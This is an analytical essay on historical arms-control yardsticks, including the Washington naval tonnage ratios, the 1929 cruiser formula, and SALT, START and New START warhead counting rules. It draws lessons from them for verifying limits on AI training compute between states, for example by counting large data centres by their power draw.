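The 1922 treaty limited the total tonnage of American, British and Japanese capital ships in the ratio 5:5:3, which Japan accepted in return for a ban on new bases in much of the Pacific. The treaty also limited each new capital ship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, so no country could use its total tonnage on a few very large ships. The three navies, the world's largest, agreed to scrap or cancel 66 capital ships, according to *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023).

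Unfinished ships caused one of the hardest arguments. The General Board, the US Navy's senior advisory body, wanted the powers to complete most of the ships they had begun, until the American and British battle fleets reached 1 million tons each. The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that all the powers stop building at once. His proposal would have required Japan to scrap the *Mutsu*, a battleship it had commissioned only weeks earlier and paid for partly with schoolchildren's donations. Japan kept the *Mutsu* and scrapped more of its older ships instead. The United States completed two battleships that were over 90% finished, and Britain, which had none under construction, was allowed to build two.

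In 1927 the British revealed that they had measured their capital ships in "legend" tons, an older British measure, instead of the agreed standard tons. According to Braisted (1991), in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, the fleet came to about 604,000 standard tons, and the real ratio was closer to 6:5:3.

### The race moves to cruisers

Cruisers were smaller, faster warships that scouted for the battle fleet and protected trade. The Washington Treaty limited each one to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number. The maximum soon became the standard size. By 1927 the British Empire was building 13 cruisers with 8-inch guns and Japan was building or planning eight, while the United States had started only two.

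The three governments met in Geneva that summer to set a total. The Americans proposed that they and Britain each have 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers. The British wanted 70 to 75 ships. Admiral Hilary Jones, the US Navy's leading specialist on arms limitation, calculated that these could come to 600,000 tons.

Tonnage could not settle this dispute, because the two navies wanted different ships. The United States wanted large, long-range cruisers because it had few overseas bases, while Britain wanted many smaller ones to patrol its long trade routes from bases all over the world. Under a 300,000-ton limit, the United States could have 30 cruisers of the largest size, but Britain's 70 would have to average less than 4,300 tons. The conference broke up without an agreement, and by early 1929 Congress had raised the number of American cruisers with 8-inch guns to 23, including those not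 yet started.

### The yardstick of 1929

Herbert Hoover, who became president in March 1929, hoped a formula would end the deadlock. If an older or more lightly armed cruiser counted as a fixed fraction of a new heavy one, each navy could build the ships it wanted and the two could still be equal. Jones had suggested something similar to the State Department in February. Hugh Gibson, an American ambassador, announced the idea in April at a League of Nations disarmament commission, in a speech he had prepared with Hoover. The navy had no part in it, according to *A Study of the General Board of the U.S. Navy, 1929-1933* (Price, 1989).

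Newspapers called the formula the "yardstick". Time magazine reported in May that Gibson had put the "Hoover Formula" back in his briefcase when the commission adjourned, and Gibson told a British diplomat that it was ready in the president's safe. Hall (1982) established from both governments' records, in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, that Hoover had in fact only been thinking about the problem.

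The British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, agreed at once to measure parity with a yardstick and asked for an American naval officer to help work it out. The American ambassador in London, Charles Dawes, forwarded MacDonald's letter to Washington (Dawes (1929), in *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes) to the Secretary of State*). Henry Stimson, Hoover's Secretary of State, sent principles instead of an officer. In a telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes)* (1929), he proposed to count displacement, guns and age, but not speed or armour. He did not expect "a mathematical nicety". Later in July, another State Department telegram made a new 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns the standard. Every other cruiser would count for less according to its age and guns, and the two fleets would have to be equal in 1936.

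Jones had meanwhile given Hoover a formula:

combat value = displacement × age factor × gun factor.

The age factor started at 1 and fell by 0.02 a year, so a 20-year-old cruiser kept 60% of its value. The gun factor was 1 for 8-inch guns and 0.96 for 6-inch guns. The difference was small because the lighter guns fired faster and, in Jones's view, were just as effective at normal battle ranges.

The General Board thought any such formula unsound, but in August it supplied one that left out guns:

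combat value = displacement × age factor, where age factor = 1 − (n − 2)(n + 7) ÷ K.

Here n is the ship's age in years and K is a constant. Braisted reports that the Board left a 20-year-old cruiser with half its value, which implies a K of 972. The two formulas give different values for the same ship:

| | Jones | General Board |
|---|---|---|
| Age factor at 10 years | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Factor for 6-inch guns | 0.96 | Not used |
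| Value of a 10-year-old, 7,500-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns | 5,760 tons | 6,450 tons |
| Tonnage of such ships equal to 100,000 tons of new heavy cruisers | 130,000 | 116,000 |

Two American formulas from the same summer therefore differed by 14,000 tons for every 100,000 tons of new heavy cruisers.

### Why no formula was adopted

The General Board's main objection was that a navy's strength is not the sum of its ships' strengths, because different types of ship have different tasks. When Stimson suggested a scale on which 8,100 tons of heavy cruiser would equal 9,000 tons of light cruiser or 10,000 tons of destroyer, the Board replied that a destroyer did a different job. It also thought each extra factor would only give the two sides something else to disagree about.

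The Americans never showed MacDonald the formula. In August he asked to see it, complaining that they were clearly using one because their latest proposal treated eight extra heavy cruisers as worth much less than he expected. By then Gibson had suggested that each side state the smallest fleet it could accept, and that the yardstick "could be made to fit in with the result thus achieved". Hall concludes that the formula had become a way to justify a settlement rather than a basis for one.

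A meeting at the White House on 11 September supports that view. Britain had offered to limit itself to 50 cruisers totalling 339,000 tons. The General Board wanted the same tonnage for the United States, with 21 heavy cruisers, ten existing light ones and eight new light ones. Hoover wanted a smaller fleet and told the Board's secretary to apply the yardstick. Adjusting for age reduced the eight new ships to five, and adjusting for guns as well reduced them to four and a half, which Hoover treated as four. He took this as the Board's definition of parity, and the admirals had to explain afterwards that they had confirmed only his arithmetic. That evening they accepted five new ships and a total of about 315,000 tons.

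By now the Americans wanted 21 heavy cruisers and MacDonald would accept only 18. Dawes told journalists in November that the whole difference came to 30,000 tons of cruisers out of 2.4 million tons, according to the Hawera Star's *Naval Parity* (1929). The difference was even smaller under Jones's gun factor, because 30,000 tons of heavy cruisers counted as 31,250 tons of new light ones.

Both sides acted as if more were at stake. American admirals valued the heavy ships' range and ability to survive damage, which the formula ignored. MacDonald was worried about Japan, and a formula for making the British and American fleets equal didn't address that. Japan wanted 70% of the American strength, so if the United States had 23 heavy cruisers, as it had first planned, Japan could claim 16, one more than Britain's 15.

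### Separate limits instead of a formula

At the London conference of 1930 the Americans accepted 18 heavy cruisers. When Stimson remarked there on the futility of the yardstick, Jones replied that it had been meant only for particular building programmes at a particular time. The London Treaty divided cruisers into two classes, according to whether their guns were larger than 6.1 inches, and gave each class its own limit:

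| Limit in tons | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

Japan's limit was 69.75% of the American total for these classes, almost the 70% it had demanded, but only about 60% in heavy cruisers, the ships that admirals on both sides thought essential in battle. The United States also agreed to delay finishing its last heavy cruisers, so Japan would have 72% of American strength in that class in 1935. These details come from a 2010 history by the U.S. Naval Institute. Because the limits were separate, each government could stress the percentage its public wanted to hear.

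One conversion did survive. The treaty allowed the United States to give up its last three heavy cruisers and build 15,166 tons of light cruisers in place of each. The exchange rate for those three ships had changed a great deal in a few months:

| Source of the rate | Light-cruiser tonnage for 30,000 tons of heavy cruisers |
|---|---|
| Jones's gun factor, 1929 | 31,250 |
| American delegation's plan, early 1930 | 35,000 |
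| London Treaty | 45,500 |

The guns and hulls had not changed. The treaty's figure was the amount that would bring the American cruiser total up to Britain's 339,000 tons.

### Overweight ships and Japan's exit

Governments exceeded the limits both openly and secretly. The United States converted two unfinished battlecruisers into the aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, which weighed 36,000 tons each against a limit of 33,000. It justified the excess with a clause that allowed old ships additional protection against air and submarine attack, and kept listing the carriers at 33,000 tons. Italy built battleships over the limit and France followed, according to *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022).

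Japan cheated more seriously. Naval Gazing calls Japan's Mogami-class cruisers probably the worst violators of the tonnage limit. They carried 6-inch guns, as light cruisers had to, but Japan had designed them to take 8-inch guns later. Naval Gazing estimates that a navy could hide perhaps 30% excess weight by misreporting how deep a ship sat in the water, and that anything more would become increasingly obvious. If that is right, a navy could cheat substantially on tonnage but could not secretly build a second fleet.

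In 1934 Japan gave formal notice that it would leave the treaty system when the current terms expired at the end of 1936. It now demanded a common upper limit for the three largest navies, and walked out of the second London conference in January 1936 when Britain and the United States refused. Japan therefore left openly and slowly, unlike the Soviet Union, which cheated on biological weapons in secret.

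### Failure, or a useful decade?

The R Street Institute argues that the Washington Treaty only reorganised the competition in favour of the country most willing to leave it. Samuel Eliot Morison, an American admiral and historian of the Pacific war, thought the US Navy would have been better prepared if the United States had never signed a naval treaty.

This criticism assumes that the United States would otherwise have built more. Congress had not paid for all the ships the treaties already allowed. In 1930 Admiral William Pratt, the chief American naval adviser in London, accepted a higher ratio for Japan because he doubted Congress would pay for a fleet large enough to keep the old ratio by 1936. The United States started to build up to its limits only in 1933, when Franklin Roosevelt became president. Without the treaty, the Americans would probably have built few additional ships before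 Japan withdrew, although the ban on fortifying Pacific islands left Guam and the Philippines exposed.

The limits also restrained Japan. Its economy was 18% the size of America's, according to Naval Gazing, yet the treaty gave it 60% of America's battleship tonnage, a far larger share than it could have kept in an unlimited race. Braisted thinks the 1930 treaty helped the US Navy most by making Japan stop or sharply reduce its cruiser building while the Americans caught up. According to the U.S. Naval Institute history, historians broadly agree that the treaties improved relations and saved money but did not stop naval officers from competing in design and tactics.

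The case that tonnage was a useful yardstick for a decade is therefore stronger than the case that it failed, at least for battleships. But the yardstick did not keep the treaty system in place. Maurer and Maurer attribute the 1922 agreement to governments that wanted to cut spending and to British and Japanese fear of what American shipyards could build. By the mid-1930s Japan's naval leaders no longer believed that the Americans were willing to build, and a better definition of a ton would not have changed their minds.

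### From tons to chips

H100 equivalents are at least as precise as standard tons were in 1922. The R Street Institute chose model parameters as the counterpart to tonnage, but they are a weak candidate. Chips are a closer match for ships because negotiators can agree on what the unit includes. Counting or excluding the fast memory of China's H20s would favour one side, as the choice about fuel did. Chips that a company has ordered but not received are comparable to unfinished ships.

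The cruiser rules in the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty are a warning for treaties on training compute because they capped the size of each cruiser but not the number of cruisers. MIRI's draft treaty likewise caps the compute used in each training run but not the number of runs, so laboratories would probably train many models just under the limit. The 1922 treaty's battleship rules limited both a country's total tonnage and the size of each ship, which is a precedent for limiting both a country's total chips and its largest cluster.

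Effective compute has the same weakness as the 1929 yardstick, but it is more severe. The admirals' formulas differed by about 12% on the value of a ten-year-old light cruiser, whereas estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from 1.6 to 60 times a year. The solution that worked in London, a separate limit for each class, would be harder to apply to AI because a company can move many of its chips from inference to training within weeks, while a navy needed years to replace a cruiser with a battleship.

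Ships also changed slowly. Jones took 2% a year off a cruiser's value, and the Washington Treaty restricted refits by barring larger guns and thicker side armour on existing capital ships. Even so, Britain and the United States quarrelled over whether they could alter gun mountings so that the same guns fired further. Better algorithms likewise get more capability from the same compute, but without physical work that a rival could see. A fixed limit on training compute could therefore hardly stay useful for ten years, the length of the treaty's ban on new battleships.

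## Whether to count what matters or what can be seen: missile launchers and warheads

Fifty years after the Washington Naval Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles by counting launchers. A launcher is a concrete silo in the ground or a launch tube in a submarine. Warheads, the nuclear explosives that missiles carry, do the damage, but this first agreement did not limit them.

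The two countries signed that agreement in Moscow on 26 May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). It froze launchers for long-range missiles at roughly the number each side had already built or started. The treaty text and commentary reprinted in *Interim Agreement* (2021) give these figures:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Silos for intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 (American estimate) |
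| Submarine tubes in 1972 | 656 | 740 |
| Maximum submarine tubes | 710 | 950 |
| Maximum modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

A country could exceed its 1972 number of submarine missile tubes only by dismantling one older launcher for each new tube. The agreement was to last five years and did not cover bombers.

### Why the negotiators chose launchers

The text doesn't explain the choice, but its other terms make the reason fairly clear. It provided for no inspectors, so each country would check the other with its own satellites and other national technical means. Both promised not to interfere with these or deliberately hide things from them. A silo takes months to dig and cannot be moved, so a satellite can photograph it repeatedly. Submarines are harder to follow at sea, but shipyards fit them out in the open, and the American delegation stressed that the ban on concealment applied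 there. Warheads sit under the missile's nose cone, where satellites cannot see them.

The argument over mobile missiles supports this explanation. The United States wanted to ban intercontinental missiles on mobile launchers because they would be hard to verify. The Soviet Union refused, and the agreement left these missiles out. The United States could only declare that it would consider any deployment of them inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

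Even limits on silo size needed careful definition, because a bigger silo can hold a bigger missile. In 1972 the two sides agreed not to increase silo dimensions "significantly", which they interpreted as by more than 10% to 15%. But a silo that is 15% wider and 15% deeper has 52% more volume. The next treaty, in 1979, limited the increase in volume to 32%, the amount gained by making a silo 15% wider but no deeper.

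American officials had a reasonable case for the freeze. According to their briefing notes, *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), the United States had no plans to build more land-based launchers, while the Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year. The freeze therefore stopped a Soviet build-up with little effect on American plans. The notes also mention an American advantage in "weapons", meaning warheads, which the agreement did not limit.

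### More warheads under the same limit

That advantage came from MIRVs, or multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles. A reentry vehicle is the shell that protects a warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. A missile with MIRVs carries several and can send each to a different target, but it still needs only one silo or tube.

In November 1978 the two governments agreed on figures for their launchers, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. The last column below gives warhead estimates based on typical loads for missiles with MIRVs: three on American land-based missiles and ten on submarine-based ones, and four to ten on Soviet land-based missiles and three to seven on submarine-based ones. All other missiles count as one warhead each.

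| | Launchers, 1972 | Launchers, 1978 | With MIRVs, 1978 | Warheads, 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American silos | 1,054 | 1,054 | 550 | 2,154 |
| American submarine tubes | 656 | 656 | 496 | 5,120 |
| American total | 1,710 | 1,710 | 1,046 | 7,274 |
| Soviet silos | 1,618 | 1,398 | 576 | 3,126 to 6,582 |
| Soviet submarine tubes | 740 | 950 | 128 | 1,206 to 1,718 |
| Soviet total | 2,358 | 2,348 | 704 | 4,332 to 8,300 |

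With one warhead per missile, the 1972 launchers would have carried 1,710 American warheads and 2,358 Soviet ones. By 1978 the United States had more than four times that many warheads and the Soviet Union had between 1.8 and 3.5 times as many, although the launcher totals had hardly changed. Some of the American increase came before the agreement, because the United States had begun to deploy MIRVs in 1970. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) gives a figure of about 2,200 warheads, which is close to the estimate for American silos.

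Neither country broke the agreement by adding warheads, since it expressly allowed both to modernise their missiles. The negotiators knew this could happen. On the same day, the two governments signed a treaty limiting missile defences, and they agreed that it prohibited interceptors with more than one independently guided warhead. They could have written a similar rule for offensive missiles, though it would have been harder to check. Leaving warheads out of the launcher limit was therefore at least partly a choice.

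The United States came to regret this choice. MIRVs at first widened the American lead in warheads. But Soviet land-based missiles were larger and could carry more warheads each, and *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* recounts how MIRVs let the Soviet Union overtake the United States in land-based forces.

### SALT II: one test counts for the whole type

The SALT II treaty of 1979 tried to close the gap without sending inspectors to look under nose cones. It also gave the two countries equal ceilings, which critics of SALT I had demanded. The text published by the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* sets four limits, each inside the one above it:

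| What counts | Limit for each country |
|---|---|
| All long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 in 1981 |
| Launchers of missiles with MIRVs, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 |
| Launchers of missiles with MIRVs | 1,200 |
| Land-based launchers of missiles with MIRVs | 820 |

The treaty still counted launchers, but it now had to separate those with MIRVs from those without. It did this by type instead of by individual missile. If a country had ever tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them. If a launcher had ever held or fired such a missile, every launcher of that type counted too. This was workable because each country could watch the other's flight tests from a distance.

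The rule was designed to overcount. The Soviet Union had tested three types of land-based missile both with a single warhead and with several, and every missile of those types counted as having several. The treaty also included in the MIRV total every launcher in two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, presumably because satellite images could not show which silos held which missiles.

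A country could escape the rule only by making the difference visible. New launchers for missiles with and without MIRVs had to look different from the outside. The Soviet Union also promised to alter 31 tanker aircraft, built on the same design as one of its bombers, so that anyone could see they were unable to do a bomber's job. (The two sides could not settle the status of another Soviet aircraft, the Backfire bomber, in the same way.)

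SALT II still counted a missile with three warheads the same as one with ten. But it barred each side from putting more warheads on an existing type of missile than it had already tested, and it capped the one new land-based type allowed to each side at ten warheads per missile. The US Senate never ratified the treaty.

### START I: a fixed number for each type

START I, which the two countries signed in 1991, counted each missile's warheads by its type. The U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty* limits each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers and to 6,000 warheads "attributed" to them. An agreed list assigned a number of warheads to every existing type of missile. If the number was eight, each missile of that type counted as eight warheads, even if it carried four.

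Each new type of missile was counted as carrying the highest number of warheads that a country had tested on it. A test in which the missile went through the manoeuvres for releasing ten warheads counted as a test of ten, even if it released none. Both sides had to broadcast the technical data from their flight tests and could encrypt it in no more than 11 tests a year.

The drafters also anticipated that a country might build a very large missile, test it with one small warhead and add more later. For many new types they therefore set a minimum:

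attributed warheads ≥ 0.4 × the missile's payload ÷ the weight of its lightest tested warhead, rounded down.

A missile with a 2,100-kilogram payload and a single 100-kilogram warhead would count as at least eight warheads, because 0.4 × 2,100 ÷ 100 is 8.4.

Countries could lower the number of warheads counted per missile for some existing missile types, by up to 1,250 warheads in total. If they lowered it by more than two per missile, they had to destroy the platform that held the warheads and fit a new one, which made it slower to put the warheads back.

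Inspectors could now visit missile bases and check that a missile carried no more warheads than the number attributed to it. They did not have to establish the exact number, so each side revealed less about its forces.

Bombers had more generous rules. Each American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as 10 warheads but was allowed to carry 20. The Soviet equivalent counted as 8 and could carry 16. Any of these bombers beyond the first 150 American or 180 Soviet ones counted at full capacity. A bomber that carried only other nuclear weapons, such as bombs, counted as one warhead.

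### New START: real warheads and token bombers

The New START treaty of 2010 set three limits for each side: 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. The third limit was meant to stop either country from using spare launchers to exceed the first two limits quickly.

For missiles, the treaty replaced the attributed number with the number of reentry vehicles actually on board. Each country told the other when a missile entered or left service, and inspectors could check individual missiles. If the host said an object on a missile was not nuclear, inspectors could test it with a radiation detector.

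The same method would not have worked for bombers. The State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that neither country kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day. An exact count of loaded weapons would have been zero, so the two sides agreed to count each bomber as one warhead. The analysis justifies this low figure by saying that bombers fly too slowly to be first-strike weapons.

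To see how much the rules matter, take an American force of 100 submarine missiles, each with room for eight warheads but carrying four, and 100 bombers, each able to carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles. Assume that START I attributes eight warheads to that type of missile:

| | Full capacity | START I count | New START count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 submarine missiles | 800 | 800 | 400 |
| 100 bombers | 2,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
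| Total | 2,800 | 1,800 | 500 |

The bombers alone count as 1,000 warheads under START I and 100 under New START. The whole force would use up 30% of START I's limit of 6,000 and 32% of New START's limit of 1,550. New START's limit is about three-quarters lower, but it would be hardly any stricter for this force.

The Federation of American Scientists (2010) called the bomber rule "fake". Its main objection was that a country could use the room the rule saved under the warhead limit to put more warheads on fast ballistic missiles. In the example, the 100 bombers leave room for 1,450 missile warheads under New START. If they counted as 1,000 warheads, as in START I, they would leave room for only 550. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that START I had also undercounted bomber weapons. It added that satellites could still track the number of Russian bombers, though not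 the warheads stored at their bases.

### An agreed fiction

The State Department's analysis says that "warhead" in New START means "a unit of account", a description that fits all these counting rules well. Both sides accept a number they know is inaccurate because both can check it. Counting ten warheads for a bomber that can carry 20 is inaccurate, but a government that knows the number of bombers can work out the total without knowing what is in the other side's bunkers.

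Greater access made the fictions more accurate. With satellites alone, negotiators could count launchers. By watching flight tests, they could tell which missile types had MIRVs. With inspectors at the bases, they could put an upper limit on each missile's warheads and later count them.

It also matters whether a rule overcounts or undercounts. SALT II's rule for missile types overcounted. If a country had secretly moved from one warhead to several on a type it had already tested with several, its count would not have changed, and its rival would already have assumed that those missiles carried several. New START's bomber rule undercounted and left a large reserve outside the limit. Overcounting protects the rival better, but it gives a country no credit for deploying fewer warheads than the rule assumes.

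### After February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no treaty has replaced it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, no treaty limits US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972.

The two sides had already lost their means of checking compliance. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped sharing data, and the United States then stopped sharing its own. After that, Washington could only roughly estimate the Russian total. It reported that Russia was probably near the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may have slightly exceeded it. A limit on actual warheads had been the most accurate yardstick used during and after the Cold War, but it also depended most on co-operation.

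Russia offered in September 2025 to keep to New START's main limits for another year, without verification. The United States never formally answered, and Trump rejected the idea, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*. Two days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. On 11 February, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would hold its forces steady for now if the United States did, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*.

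Six months later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two countries were not holding talks on the subject. When Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control negotiations (Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). According to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), Trump wants a new treaty to include China, but China has little reason to accept limits while it has just over 600 warheads and the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each.

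Without limits, each country can add warheads to launchers it already has. The Federation of American Scientists estimates the possible increases as follows:

| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | About 400 |
| Submarine missiles | 400 to 500 realistically | 200 to 300 |
| Bombers | Up to 800 weapons available | Hundreds |

The United States could expand its deployed arsenal fastest by loading its bombers, which would take days or weeks, whereas adding warheads to its submarines would take many months. New START's count was therefore least accurate for the weapons whose numbers could increase most quickly.

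The Federation considers it implausible that the three countries will soon admit each other's inspectors. One of its researchers has co-written a proposal for states to check launchers and bombers by satellite instead. A treaty verified this way would probably have to return to counting launchers, roughly as in 1972.

### Counting every large data centre as a training site

An AI treaty could use a similar fiction by counting every data centre that draws more than 100 megawatts as if all of its power went to training frontier models. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, a 100-megawatt site can power about 71,000 of them.

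The 1972 treaty on missile defences is a precedent for limiting a technology by its power. It restricted certain radars if their average power in watts, multiplied by their antenna area in square metres, exceeded 3 million. Negotiators did not have to agree on how well the radars' electronics worked.

Take countries A and B again, with 10 million and 2 million H100e. At 1.4 kilowatts each, A's chips draw 14,000 megawatts and B's draw 2,800. Assume that they are all in large data centres, and that A uses 20% of its power for frontier training and B uses 50%:

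| | Country A | Country B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power used for frontier training | 2,800 MW | 1,400 MW | 2 to 1 |
| Power the rule counts | 14,000 MW | 2,800 MW | 5 to 1 |

The rule greatly overstates the power A uses for training, but it makes the count much easier. A rival can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment and electricity supply without knowing what the chips are computing. The two sides also avoid arguing about whether reinforcement learning is training or inference. Most importantly, the count already includes the chips A could use for a breakout. A could move all its chips to training within weeks and increase its training power fivefold, but the count would stay at 14,000 megawatts. B would have taken that possibility into account when it signed.

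Which country this hurts depends on the arrangement. Under an equal ceiling of 5,000 megawatts, A would have to shut down 9,000 megawatts, almost two-thirds of its total, even though its training used well under 5,000. B could add 2,200 megawatts. The rule would penalise the country that runs the most AI for customers, which at present is the United States. If the two countries instead froze the counted ratio at 5 to 1, A would lose nothing and could legally raise its training power fivefold, while B could only double its own.

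A power count also puts a country with inefficient chips at a disadvantage. Chinese AI chips generally need more power than Nvidia's for the same work. If B's chips needed twice as much power as Nvidia's, its 2 million H100e would draw 5,600 megawatts. B would be over the 5,000-megawatt ceiling, although it had only a fifth of A's computing capacity.

Companies that run large data centres for other purposes, such as storing video or forecasting the weather, would want exemptions. The treaty could require a visible difference, as SALT II did for the Soviet tankers, but a building full of AI chips can look much like one full of ordinary servers, so inspectors would probably have to go inside.

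The rule would leave two gaps. A country could build 28 data centres of 99 megawatts each, which together would draw almost as much power as all of B's chips but count as zero. The drafters could lower the threshold or count neighbouring sites as one. Better chips would be harder to deal with. If new chips did twice as much work per watt, the country that installed them first would double its training capacity without raising its count, much as MIRVs let a country add warheads without adding launchers. SALT II counted launchers of MIRVed missiles separately, and an AI treaty could similarly count a megawatt of newer chips as two, but the parties would then need to know which chips each data centre contained.

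A gentler rule could follow New START's treatment of bombers and count power for inference at a tenth of its real value. A's total would then be 2,800 + 1,120 = 3,920 megawatts, and B's would be 1,400 + 140 = 1,540 megawatts. Both would be under the ceiling of 5,000, and the ratio of about 2.5 to 1 would be close to the real one. But inspectors would have to confirm which data centres were running inference, and A could still switch them to training. Bombers have a similar weakness, since crews can load them quickly, but the State Department defended their discount on the grounds that they fly slowly. The nearest equivalent in AI is that a large training run takes months, which would give B time to respond only if it noticed the switch near the start.

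## Equal numbers or offsetting advantages

Two rivals can be balanced if they have equal totals on every measure that matters, or if each leads on some measures and the advantages roughly cancel out. The 1972 freeze on missile launchers relied on offsetting advantages. It left the Soviet Union with about 2,360 launchers and the United States with 1,710, and the Nixon administration had to persuade Congress that this was fair.

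### Senator Jackson's objection

Officials argued that the United States made up the difference with its multiple warheads, long-range bombers, overseas bases and better technology, according to a Baltimore Sun editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972). The agreement left all of these out. The Soviet Union had wanted to count American "forward-based systems", the aircraft and missiles that could strike it from allied territory, but had dropped the demand.

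The administration also defended the freeze by predicting that, without it, the Soviet Union would build 1,000 more intercontinental missiles in five years and expand its fleet of modern missile submarines to over 90. William Van Cleave, a political scientist who had advised the American negotiators, told a Senate committee that officials had until recently expected Soviet building to level off. In *Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems*, Van Cleave (1972) instead compared the agreement with the position in November 1969, when the talks began and each side had about 1,040 launchers for intercontinental missiles. By that comparison, the United States had lost ground during the negotiations.

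Van Cleave also thought signing an unequal agreement was worse than merely being behind. Congress would be "codifying it as the law of the land", and other governments would conclude that the United States had accepted a weaker position and adjust their policies.

Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington state, objected that the American advantages would not last. "You cannot freeze technology," he said. The agreement limited the number of American launchers but did not stop Soviet engineers from developing multiple-warhead missiles of their own, and by 1978 the Soviet Union had deployed hundreds of them.

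### The amendment and its effect

Jackson knew he could not defeat the agreement, so he proposed an amendment asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to "levels of intercontinental strategic forces inferior" to those allowed the Soviet Union. The Senate adopted it by 56 votes to 35 on 14 September 1972 (Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*). When the U.S. Congress (1972) approved the agreement later that month, it also endorsed the "principle of equality" that Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had announced in Moscow.

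The wording was narrower than it sounds. It applied to treaty limits, so equal ceilings would satisfy it even if the actual forces were unequal. It protected only the United States, so a treaty could still set lower limits for the Soviet Union. It also covered only "intercontinental" forces, which left out American aircraft in Europe. Jackson accepted that omission, which favored the United States, while seeking equal numbers where the Soviet Union was ahead.

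Jackson also kept changing what had to be equal. Michael Krepon collected his speeches in *The Jackson Amendment* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009). On 3 August Jackson wanted the same number of land-based and sea-based missiles. On 11 August he wanted equal launchers, adjusted for how much the missiles could carry, and by 7 September he was including bombers. Krepon thinks Jackson meant to make himself the judge of whether the next treaty was good enough. The administration backed the amendment, but in the same week a Pentagon spokesman said that since the agreement ruled out superiority in missile numbers, "we are recommending technological superiority".

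The next agreement would be a treaty, which needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so the White House took Jackson seriously. Nixon let him choose the general who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks, according to the Department of Defense's official history, *SALT II*. In late 1972 American officials considered three equal limits on each side's combined total of missile launchers and bombers: about 2,200 (the American level), 2,500 (the Soviet level) or 1,500 (a deep cut for both). Each side could choose its own mix. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, thought Moscow would accept the Soviet level most readily but doubted that Congress would pay for the extra American weapons.

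Kissinger still preferred offsetting advantages. In Moscow in March 1974, he discussed letting the Soviet Union have more launchers in return for an American lead in missiles with multiple warheads. He recalls in Time's *The Detente Dilemma* that Brezhnev offered 1,100 such missiles for the United States and 1,000 for the Soviet Union. Kissinger wanted a much wider gap, and Brezhnev replied that agreeing to it would destroy him. That August, Kissinger raised the idea with the Defense Secretary, James Schlesinger, who said that multiple warheads were "a lot of crap" if the missiles lacked the accuracy and payload to destroy Soviet silos.

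Three months later, at Vladivostok, Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford agreed on equal totals. Each country could have 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could carry multiple warheads. These figures became the basis of SALT II, according to *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (2021). Compared with 1972 levels, the limit that Jackson's principle had produced required the Soviet Union to give up about 100 weapons and let the United States add 200.

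Even at Vladivostok the two sides bargained over offsets. The Americans asked for a limit on large Soviet missiles in return for a limit on their own B-1 bombers, but admitted that 200 or 300 of the missiles "would make no difference as regards the strategic equation". They wanted the limit for its symbolic importance at home, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Brezhnev objected that the proposal would violate the principle of "equal security".

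### Throw-weight and "essential equivalence"

Schlesinger was not satisfied with equal launcher totals, because Soviet missiles were much bigger. He compared the two forces by throw-weight, the weight of warheads and related equipment that a missile can send to its target. If one country's missiles can each carry 2,000 pounds and its rival's can each carry 8,000, the rival can deliver four times as many warheads of the same weight with the same number of missiles.

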